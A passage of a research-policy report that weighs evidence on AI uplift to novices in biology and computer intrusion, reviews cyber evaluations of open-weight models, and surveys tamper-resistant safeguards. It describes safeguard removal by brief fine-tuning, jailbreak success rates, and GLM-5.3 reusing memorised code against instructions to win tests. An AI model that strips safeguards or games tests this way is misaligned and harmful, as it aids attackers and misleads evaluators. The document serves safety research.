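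A laboratory trial with newer models would help settle the matter, but in October 2026 no such trial with models from that year was publicly known. On November 6, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as something for the future. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after their participants had finished. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, their trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR expects future trials to be faster, but even one that takes half as long will usually report on models that newer ones have already replaced.

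### Biology on a computer

With nearly the same models, novices gained far more when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult questions and problems relevant to biological weapons. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using models and using the internet alone. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did longer tasks, either with or without models. Most of them did only one task, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

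With models, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Average accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. By either measure the gain is much larger than the laboratory estimate, and this time the interval excludes zero effect.

The novices with models scored higher on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology problem, they scored 53% and the internet group scored 58%, a negligible difference. Both groups had received the scientific paper that the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the task models help with most, finding the right source. If so, the result supports the view that models help amateurs even when the information is public. But this one problem is weak evidence, because the researchers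 also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

Some of the participants were novices in biology but had tested language models before. Even they often did worse than the models alone. On one test of molecular biology, a model alone answered 49% of questions correctly, while novices with models answered 25% correctly. They could often have done better by copying the model's answer. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Most tried to check what the models told them, which is sensible in general but can lead to worse answers when the checker knows much less than the model.

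The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a gain of similar size in 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. AISI tested this in a real laboratory. Workable instructions are more useful than a correct exam answer, but someone still has to carry them out. AISI also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That finding alone is weak evidence of uplift, since five of Hong and colleagues' participants completed the central tasks without any model.

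### Breaking into computers

If AI helps amateurs most with tasks that have no laboratory stage, the benefit should appear in computer intrusion. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that AISI commissioned RAND to run. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to break into practice systems, half of them with help from models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some were novices and some had technical backgrounds, but none were expert attackers. Each of the three main challenges was a complete attack made up of a series of linked steps.

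The effects on completing a whole attack were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

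The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave beginners some basic skills or the motivation to keep going. This could matter outside a trial because it would increase the number of serious attempts, even if nobody became much better at the difficult parts.

Participants in the trial used models mainly as chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later found that newer models working as agents could solve the same challenges in under an hour each, with instructions that required no real knowledge of security. This follow-up included no novices, so it does not replace the trial, but it does make the near-total failure on the harder attacks a poor guide to what a novice could achieve in 2026.

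*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports a long-term study of a single beginner who used an AI agent framework in hacking exercises. The beginner's progress suggests that an agent can make the field easier to enter, but a study of one person cannot separate the effect of the software from that of talent or practice.

### Novices compared with experts

None of this yet establishes that the least skilled gain most, and few trials have measured the gain separately at different levels of skill.

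The RAND trial comes closest to testing the claim, and its results favour it. On the easiest attack, novices gained more per person than technical participants did, so if novices are also more numerous, they gain more in total. However, the difference may be due to chance. An easy task also makes this result more likely, since it leaves skilled people little room to improve. On the harder attacks, neither group got far enough for a useful comparison.

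OpenAI's 2024 study suggests, by contrast, that AI may help experts more than novices. It included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. These increases were not statistically significant, and GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

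Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, the novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while the experts scored 22%. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The result is evidence that a model can substitute for expertise on written questions, but it does not show whether novices gain more from models than experts would.

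In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues checked whether biology experience affected how much participants benefited from the models in the cell-growing task. They found no clear difference, but since nearly all the participants were beginners, this compares people with very little experience to people with slightly more.

Hacking competitions include people with a much wider range of skill, but competitors choose whether to use AI, so the groups may differ in other ways. Hack The Box, which runs such competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* gives more mixed figures. Elite teams with AI completed challenges far faster, while some weaker teams became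 12.5% slower because they got stuck in unproductive loops. However, the solve rate of teams with AI was 3.2 times that of teams without it overall, and only 1.7 times among the top 5%. The best teams therefore gained the most in speed but less than the rest in challenges solved, at least in proportion.

Part of the experts' advantage probably comes from how they phrase their requests. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that experienced people at an in-person competition wrote prompts with more technical detail, while novices wrote poor ones that led to errors and failures. This advantage may shrink if newer models cope better with vague questions, as Rodriguez and colleagues found in biology. Such improvements should help novices more than experts, whose requests were already easier to understand.

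### What the trials leave out

All of these trials used volunteers who were not trying to hurt anyone. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study. Someone determined to do harm might work much harder, and for longer than eight weeks. They would also have to buy equipment, find somewhere to work and avoid attention, whereas the volunteers were given a stocked laboratory. Extra effort would raise a real attacker's chance of success and these obstacles would lower it, so the measured success rates could be either too high or too low as estimates of what an attacker would achieve.

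Researchers also cannot ethically ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen or attack a working hospital network, so they choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. Hong and colleagues also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one continuous project. In the RAND challenges, nobody was defending the systems under attack, whereas a real defender might notice a clumsy intruder long before the attack was complete.

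All the main trials used closed models, which is the largest gap in the evidence for a report on released ones. Hong and colleagues came closest to the conditions of an open release by removing the external filters, but they did not use models whose refusals had been removed. Findings from the other trials differ on how much refusals matter to novices. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get an answer. Refusals slowed people down in that trial, which suggests that removing them would help somewhat, though probably not enough for the people who failed the harder attacks to succeed.

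The trials also used the wrong comparison group for measuring marginal risk. In every trial, that group had the internet without AI, but an amateur who cannot get a modified open-weight model can still use an ordinary closed chatbot. To measure what an open release adds, researchers would have to give some novices the modified model and others the closed chatbot with its normal safeguards, which none of these trials did.

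## Laboratory tests of what released models can do

Novice trials are slow, and the main ones used closed models. Laboratory tests involve no novices, but they are quick enough to cover an open-weight model within weeks of its release, or even before release. Experts give the model questions to answer or a practice network to attack, and record how far it gets. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using a model often did worse than the model did alone, so testing a model alone can overstate what an amateur would achieve with it.

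Evaluators of an open-weight model also have to choose which version to test. Most people download the developer's version, but someone with harmful aims may modify it or look for a version that someone else has modified. In a worst-case evaluation, the evaluators make the model as dangerous as they can before testing it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes two ways the company adapted its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them while it could browse the web. For computer intrusion, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. In both cases they used reinforcement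 learning or similar practice to make the model better at the tasks, which removing refusals alone does not do.

The researchers then compared the adapted models with other open-weight models and with closed ones. The adapted gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in both fields under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for classifying dangerous abilities. In biology, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what other open-weight models could already do, but it did not substantially advance those abilities. OpenAI cites these results as one reason it released the model.

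The attacker in this exercise was in effect OpenAI, with staff, training methods and computers that no low-skill actor could match. The test therefore sets an upper limit on what such people could do. If a well-resourced team cannot make a model more dangerous than o3, an amateur who downloads the same model cannot do so either. An alarming result would have been harder to interpret, because it would have shown what a funded team could achieve, and amateurs would have benefited only if such a team shared its version of the model.

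This upper limit holds only if no one ever gets more out of the model than OpenAI's researchers did. People keep finding better training methods and writing better scaffolds, and they can apply them to a model released years before. The comparison with o3 is also more reassuring about ability than about risk, because OpenAI can filter o3's output and close abusers' accounts, but has no such control over a released model that people run themselves.

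The 2025 finding that gpt-oss fell short of o3 is now mainly of historical interest, because open-weight models have improved so much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's ability in computer intrusion at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026.

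GLM-5.2's successor shows why worst-case evaluation matters. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, states that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. By Z.ai's measurements, GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws, and this ability grew faster than the company expected. Anyone with comparable resources could have begun similar training as soon as GLM-5.2 was public. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would therefore have understated, by a fair margin, what the model could do after further training.

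### What refusals conceal

OpenAI's approach is expensive, and other developers had published little like it. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Meta did not disclose the methods or results of its tests of whether its models could help with weapons, Alibaba apparently tested its Qwen2.5 models only with their safeguards in place, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its models. Four researchers from the nonprofit FAR.AI wrote the toolkit, which is software for a cheaper kind of worst-case evaluation. It removes a model's safeguards and compares the model before and after. It is meant to uncover abilities the model already has, whereas OpenAI also tried to add new ones.

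Ideally, the researchers would have asked realistic dangerous questions and had experts mark the answers. They knew of no such set of questions and answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. Instead they made two separate measurements. They counted how often a model complied with 1,111 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, with another language model as the judge. They also gave the model multiple-choice questions on related knowledge, and multiplied the two results:

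effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The safety gap is how much this number rises when someone removes the safeguards. The researchers measured it in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that it increased with model size. An invented example shows how this can happen even if refusal training works equally well at every size.

| | Small model | Large model |
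|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35% | 75% |
| Compliance with safeguards | 10% | 10% |
| Compliance without safeguards | 90% | 90% |
| Effective capability with safeguards | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Effective capability without safeguards | 31.5% | 67.5% |
| Safety gap | 28 points | 60 points |

With safeguards in place, the large model and the small one appear almost equally harmless. Once the safeguards are removed, the large model can do more harm, so a developer who tests only the finished product will underestimate the danger of a large model by more than that of a small one.

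The formula gives only a rough estimate, because multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as accurate on the harmful requests as on the multiple-choice questions. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than writing out a workable procedure, and a model that guesses at random among four options still scores 25%. A stripped model could therefore comply with every request but get the important ones wrong. The trend with model size is more convincing than any single value, since this weakness affects small and large models alike.

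### Kimi K3 on a practice network

Computer intrusion is easier to test realistically because evaluators can build a network and let a model attack it. UK AISI uses narrow tasks to measure particular skills. It also uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with built-in flaws, to test whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot was offering as a hosted service but whose weights it had not yet published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model is given a flaw and has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, with partial credit for each stage on the way to full control of the targeted software.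 The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | well above Kimi K3 |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field, but it wrote no exploit that gave full control. The most capable closed models wrote such exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so a member of the public would get less from those models than these results suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

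On the practice network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could be useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company they attack, because each attempt is cheap. The evaluators let the model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Most hosts charged $3 per million input tokens later that month, so an attempt that used the full allowance would cost about $300, although the exact price depends on how much text the model writes and on discounts for repeated input.

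The practice network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders or defensive software, the evaluators imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had ensured that a route to the goal existed. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each of 32 steps, the intruder would finish unnoticed only about 19% of the time. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems. The finding is still serious because many small businesses and public offices presumably run such systems.

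K3's result was also a floor, since nobody outside Moonshot could retrain the model before its weights were public.

### GLM-5.3 and the comparison with Mythos

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than the score of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5.

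CAISI published its own assessment on September 17. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for this kind of work, about four months behind the leading US systems.

Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The tests compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and offered only to selected defenders of important software. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

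Anthropic also used a private test of whether models can take control of programs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives success rates of 4% for GLM-5.3, 6% for Mythos Preview and 0% for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 succeeded on four of 100 tasks. Its lead over Kimi K3 would not be conclusive on its own, but GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also failed on these tasks, which makes a real improvement more likely.

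A model comparable to Mythos Preview can still be well behind the best closed models. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of Anthropic's attempts on ExploitBench, while in July the leading closed models in the British and American assessment had written full exploits for 49% of the flaws. The teams may have set up the test differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But they fit CAISI's view that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the closed models of the spring and was still behind those of the autumn.

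Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for flaws that nobody had reported. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes one session in which the model found several flaws in a browser component and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a person's computer if that person visited a malicious web page. In another test, the researchers gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about previously disclosed flaws. It combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention.

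The low price supports the claim that money is a weak barrier. The 20 minutes are harder to interpret because a security researcher did the work, and he or she knew which flaws to choose and what a working result would look like. An amateur might need far longer or might never succeed.

### Which results have independent support

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models, competes with free ones such as GLM-5.3, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Tom's Hardware points out. Anthropic also argues in its report that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview was sensible. This is a reason to look for the same results from other sources, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

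The broad finding is well supported. CAISI, which does not sell AI models, reached a similar conclusion before Anthropic published. Z.ai had described the model as unusually capable, although a developer has reasons to advertise its product. The security research firm Irregular tested the officially released version. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the firm's best result so far for an open-weight model. The attacks drew on real incidents and required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures.

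Completing a scenario "at least once" is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts counts the same as one that always succeeds. Even by this standard, GLM-5.3 was well behind the leading closed models, which completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenarios were not identical across tests, but the differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

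The results of Anthropic's private test and its sessions with researchers are less well supported than those of ExploitBench, which outsiders can repeat. Outsiders cannot check the private tasks, and the results of a session depend on the skilled researcher taking part.

Irregular also found a problem that could affect many such tests. In a separate exercise, its researchers planted flaws in publicly available software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model used code it remembered from training, presumably because knowing the original makes an alteration easier to notice. It often did this even when the researchers forbade it. Remembered code might also help on ExploitBench, which consists of known flaws in public software. It would be a weaker explanation for the discovery of unreported flaws in Anthropic's sessions, since no answers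 had been published. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code, so this inflates scores in general more than it favors GLM-5.3.

### Willingness to help and useful help

The released models refused almost nothing in these attack simulations. Irregular recorded no refusals from GLM-5.3. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused nothing in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, which covered computer attacks and biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. SaferAI could not complete the computer-attack test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often.

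Anthropic, by contrast, found that the official version of GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, but that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The two findings can both be true because someone who asks a chatbot for a weapon has stated a harmful aim, while an agent working through a practice network receives technical tasks that a security professional might also set. An amateur may not need a modified model for such technical tasks, since the original already carries them out.

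The organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested a much wider range of requests in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. Its researchers covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse they had identified, and graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They asked each question once and did not follow up, so a persistent user would probably get more from the models than the researchers did.

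The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway, which a simple count of warnings would have recorded as safe behavior. They complied with 17% of requests when the user stated an openly harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. They refused questions about explosives around 80% of the time but complied with about two-thirds of requests about planning and avoiding detection. Developers seem to have trained them mainly on the questions they expected dangerous people to ask.

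Two of the 27 models were public versions from which other people had removed the safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, as one would expect after refusal removal, though two models are a small sample. In FAR.AI's formula, they would score near the maximum for compliance, and their danger would depend on the accuracy of their answers, so they were not necessarily the most helpful models in the pilot. Removing refusals can also make a model's other answers worse.

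A model may be willing to answer a request without giving useful help, so Tech Against Terrorism compared the answers with what a search engine could provide. An automated system ran web searches equivalent to each request and gathered what a competent person might find in a similar amount of time. The graders then judged how much the model's answer added. About a third of all responses gave meaningful help by this standard. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information, and nine gave at least one that was also accurate and specific enough to act on.

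This comparison is better than counting refusals, and it is close to what Kapoor and colleagues mean by marginal risk. But "at least one" is easy to meet when each model gave about 90 responses. The baseline also represents a competent searcher, so an amateur who searches badly would gain more information from a model's answer than the comparison indicates. The pilot doesn't show whether an amateur could use that information, because it had no participants who tried.

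### How much of the success came from the experts

The tests relied on different amounts of human skill. In OpenAI's study, experts retrained the model. In Anthropic's search for new flaws, they worked alongside the model. The results from ExploitBench and the practice networks are the most relevant to amateurs because the model worked mostly alone. Experts still prepared those tests by choosing the flaw or providing access to the network, and by writing the scaffold in which the model worked.

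An amateur can download a scaffold as easily as a model, and the follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues suggests that writing the instructions takes little skill. But the amateur would still have to find a target and a way into it. GLM-5.3 is also too large for ordinary home computers, so most amateurs would have to use a host that tolerates what they are doing.

Running a program immediately shows whether it works, and an agent can use the result to try again without understanding why the last attempt failed. This makes up for one of an amateur's main handicaps, which is that they can't tell good advice from bad. A novice in a laboratory doesn't get this help. In Hong and colleagues' trial, many people ordered the wrong materials on a model's advice and saw nothing on the screen to indicate the mistake.

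## Experiments on safeguards built into the weights

Unlike an external filter, refusal training is copied along with an open-weight model, but people with modest skills can undo it. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that better withstand deliberate changes to the weights, a property called tamper resistance.

Researchers test such a safeguard by attacking it themselves, training the protected model further on harmful material and measuring how much of the unwanted ability or behavior returns. They count this training in steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. They also measure how much the safeguard reduces the model's ordinary abilities, because replacing the weights with random numbers would make any model perfectly safe but also useless.

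### Why refusal training is easy to undo

Developers add refusal training late, after a model has learned chemistry, programming and other subjects from an enormous amount of text. Because the model can learn to decline requests without losing what it knows, most of this knowledge remains. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study which found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely alters them. An attacker only has to remove this wrapper to use the abilities.

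Removing a model's safeguards takes very little training. In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 2 chat model on harmful questions and answers, then graded its replies to other harmful requests. The share of replies that received the highest harmfulness score rose from 0.3% before this training to 50% after ten examples and 80% after 100. Ten examples cannot teach a model much about any subject, so most of the information in the harmful replies must already have been in the weights.

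Stronger defences therefore try either to limit the model's harmful knowledge, so that it is less useful for misuse even if its refusals are removed, or to make tampering fail or ruin the model.

### Data filtering

In data filtering, the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tried this with biology. In place of real weapons knowledge, they used WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless but closely related expert knowledge in subjects such as virology and genetic engineering.

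Their filter has two stages. The first compares each document with a list of technical terms and lets through those that contain almost none of them, more than 90% of the total. In the second, a small language model reads the remaining documents and picks out the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on all the data and others on filtered data. For most of the training, they threw out every document that the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the total, as a precaution.

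The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they had to assess each answer without comparing it to the others. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

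These 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two AI chips, which anyone could rent for roughly $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a person who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for very little money. They expect suitable training material to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and they think a good collection of documents could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Real weapons material would presumably be harder to assemble than the harmless substitute. But nobody knows how good the material has to be, so this obstacle may be smaller than it looks.

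Filtering is limited mainly because someone can supply the missing knowledge from outside. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a short scientific text that contained the answer, and the models answered well. Adding a second defence, circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, made the models fail this test too. No combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied texts.

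O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool adds little in such cases, because the person could have searched directly. That is convincing for an expert, but an amateur might still need the model to explain the search results. The one relevant result from the novice trials slightly supports O'Brien and colleagues, because the group with models lost its advantage when Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the source paper.

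Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns a technical fact from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, while a tendency such as rudeness or readiness to comply needs no precise information and can arise from almost any text. They also tried going beyond filtering by training models on false biology, but this had no clear benefit, and the models' scores on the biology questions often rose.

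These results all come from testing small models that O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make competitive, using questions with fixed answers. A much larger model might be able to work out some of the missing facts from facts it did learn, and no published test of this kind covers a model anywhere near the size of Kimi K3.

### Unlearning

Developers have to filter training data before training, so using filtering to remove a dangerous ability discovered afterwards would mean training the model again from the beginning. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Some methods train the model to predict dangerous text badly, while others change the internal activity that such text produces until it no longer carries useful information. Both kinds usually include training on ordinary text to protect the model's other abilities.

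Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested one method of each type, LLMU and RMU, on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 26 different attacks on each protected model and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on unrelated subjects. It also includes their own method, TAR.

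| | Other subjects | Biology before tampering | Biology after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Before tampering, unlearning brought the biology score close to guessing and lowered scores elsewhere by less than two points. Tampering then restored about 86% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, and 77% for LLMU. The knowledge had mostly remained in the weights, in a form the model could not use until someone trained it further. A developer who tested only the finished product would have seen no difference between this model and one that had never had the knowledge.

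### Training against simulated tampering

TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance", starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. The developer attacks a copy of the model with a short run of harmful training, checks how much dangerous ability the copy has regained, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer then repeats the process with a new attack. Tamirisa and colleagues did this 750 times, with simulated attacks of 64 steps.

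The objective has two levels because it contains one training process inside another:

inner level: θ′ = attack(θ)

outer level: choose θ to minimise λ₁ · E[S(θ′)] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will release, and θ′ for those weights after an attacker has trained them on harmful text. S is a penalty that is small when the tampered model remains safe, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. R is a penalty that grows when the released model predicts ordinary text badly or when its internal activity drifts from what it was. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. The developer looks for weights that work normally and would stay safe after someone tried to make them dangerous.

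The choice of S mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding the defender when the tampered model was uncertain, meaning that it spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words. This eventually hindered the simulated attacker from the first step to the last. When they used the more obvious choice, rewarding the defender for the tampered model's large errors on harmful text, the errors became enormous for the first few steps of an attack and then fell back to normal.

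After tampering, the model scored 35% on biology, 27% on chemical security and 29% on computer security, all much closer to guessing than with the unlearning methods. The safeguard also lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is more than most developers would accept. Some attacks still succeeded, especially those unlike the attacks used in training. A version of TAR designed to preserve the model's refusals, rather than its ignorance of dangerous subjects, was much weaker. After tampering, that model complied with well over 60% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model, and its score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

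*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness of earlier methods to simulated attacks that were too short. Longer ones are expensive, because TAR needs a new attack for every adjustment of the original. The paper's method, PATCHER, saves most of this expense. The developer runs one attack of several hundred steps and records the total change it makes to the weights, called δ. The developer then reuses δ for up to 1,000 adjustments, with this objective:

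minimise α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

L measures how badly the model does at giving safe answers to harmful requests. The first term applies to the weights after the attack, the second applies to the weights as released, and α sets the balance between them. The researchers mostly weighted the two equally, because training on the first term alone sometimes produced incoherent answers.

In the main experiment, a tampered model with 1.5 billion parameters complied with 56% of harmful requests on one test after ordinary safety training and 18% after PATCHER. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long, or about 1.5 times with a version that runs the two stages in parallel, and the model could still learn mathematics just as well afterwards. But the protection weakened as the attacker used more data, or when the harmful data differed from the data in the simulated attacks. With one such dataset,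 the model complied with 71% of requests on the same test after PATCHER, compared with 76% after ordinary safety training. A developer cannot know in advance which data attackers will use, so this last result is probably the better guide to what would happen after a release.

In the same comparison, a model with TAR complied with 91% of harmful requests after tampering, far more than a model with ordinary safety training did. The researchers had an interest in TAR doing badly, and the setting differed from the one TAR was designed for. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a defence that only its inventors have tested.

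### Models that stop working when someone tampers with them

In *SDD*, short for "self-degraded defense", Chen and colleagues tried to ensure that tampering would make a model useless, rather than trying to keep the tampered model safe. The developer collects harmful requests and pairs each with a well-written answer to an unrelated question, so that a request for help with bullying might get a short biography of a novelist. The developer then trains the model on about 8,000 of these pairs.

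An attacker who wants harmful answers has to train the model away from the answers it already gives to harmful requests. These are normally refusals, and the model can lose them without harm to its other abilities. In a model with SDD, they are examples of good, informative writing. Chen and colleagues argue that training the model to avoid them damages its ability to write good answers to anything.

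Chen and colleagues' results fit this account. After training on 100 harmful examples, the unprotected Llama 2 chat model gave answers with the highest harmfulness score 80% of the time, while the version with SDD gave none. The SDD model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 47% to 29%, where guessing scores 25%. After harmless fine-tuning it scored 49%, so honest users would not have noticed a loss of accuracy. They might notice the odd replies to harmful requests, and Chen and colleagues made a variant that begins those replies with an explicit refusal.

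The safeguard's weak point is its assumption that tampering has to do this much damage. It would not protect against any form of tampering that could change the unwanted answers and leave the rest of the model intact. Chen and colleagues used a small number of attacks on fairly old models.

### TamperBench

Each of these research teams chose its own attacks, models and measures, so the results were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which Casper and colleagues observed that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred steps. TamperBench is a set of common tests meant to settle such disputes.

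Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and five were versions of one Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added a defence. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 variations and kept the one that produced the most harmful model. They graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher grades for answers that complied, were specific and sounded convincing.

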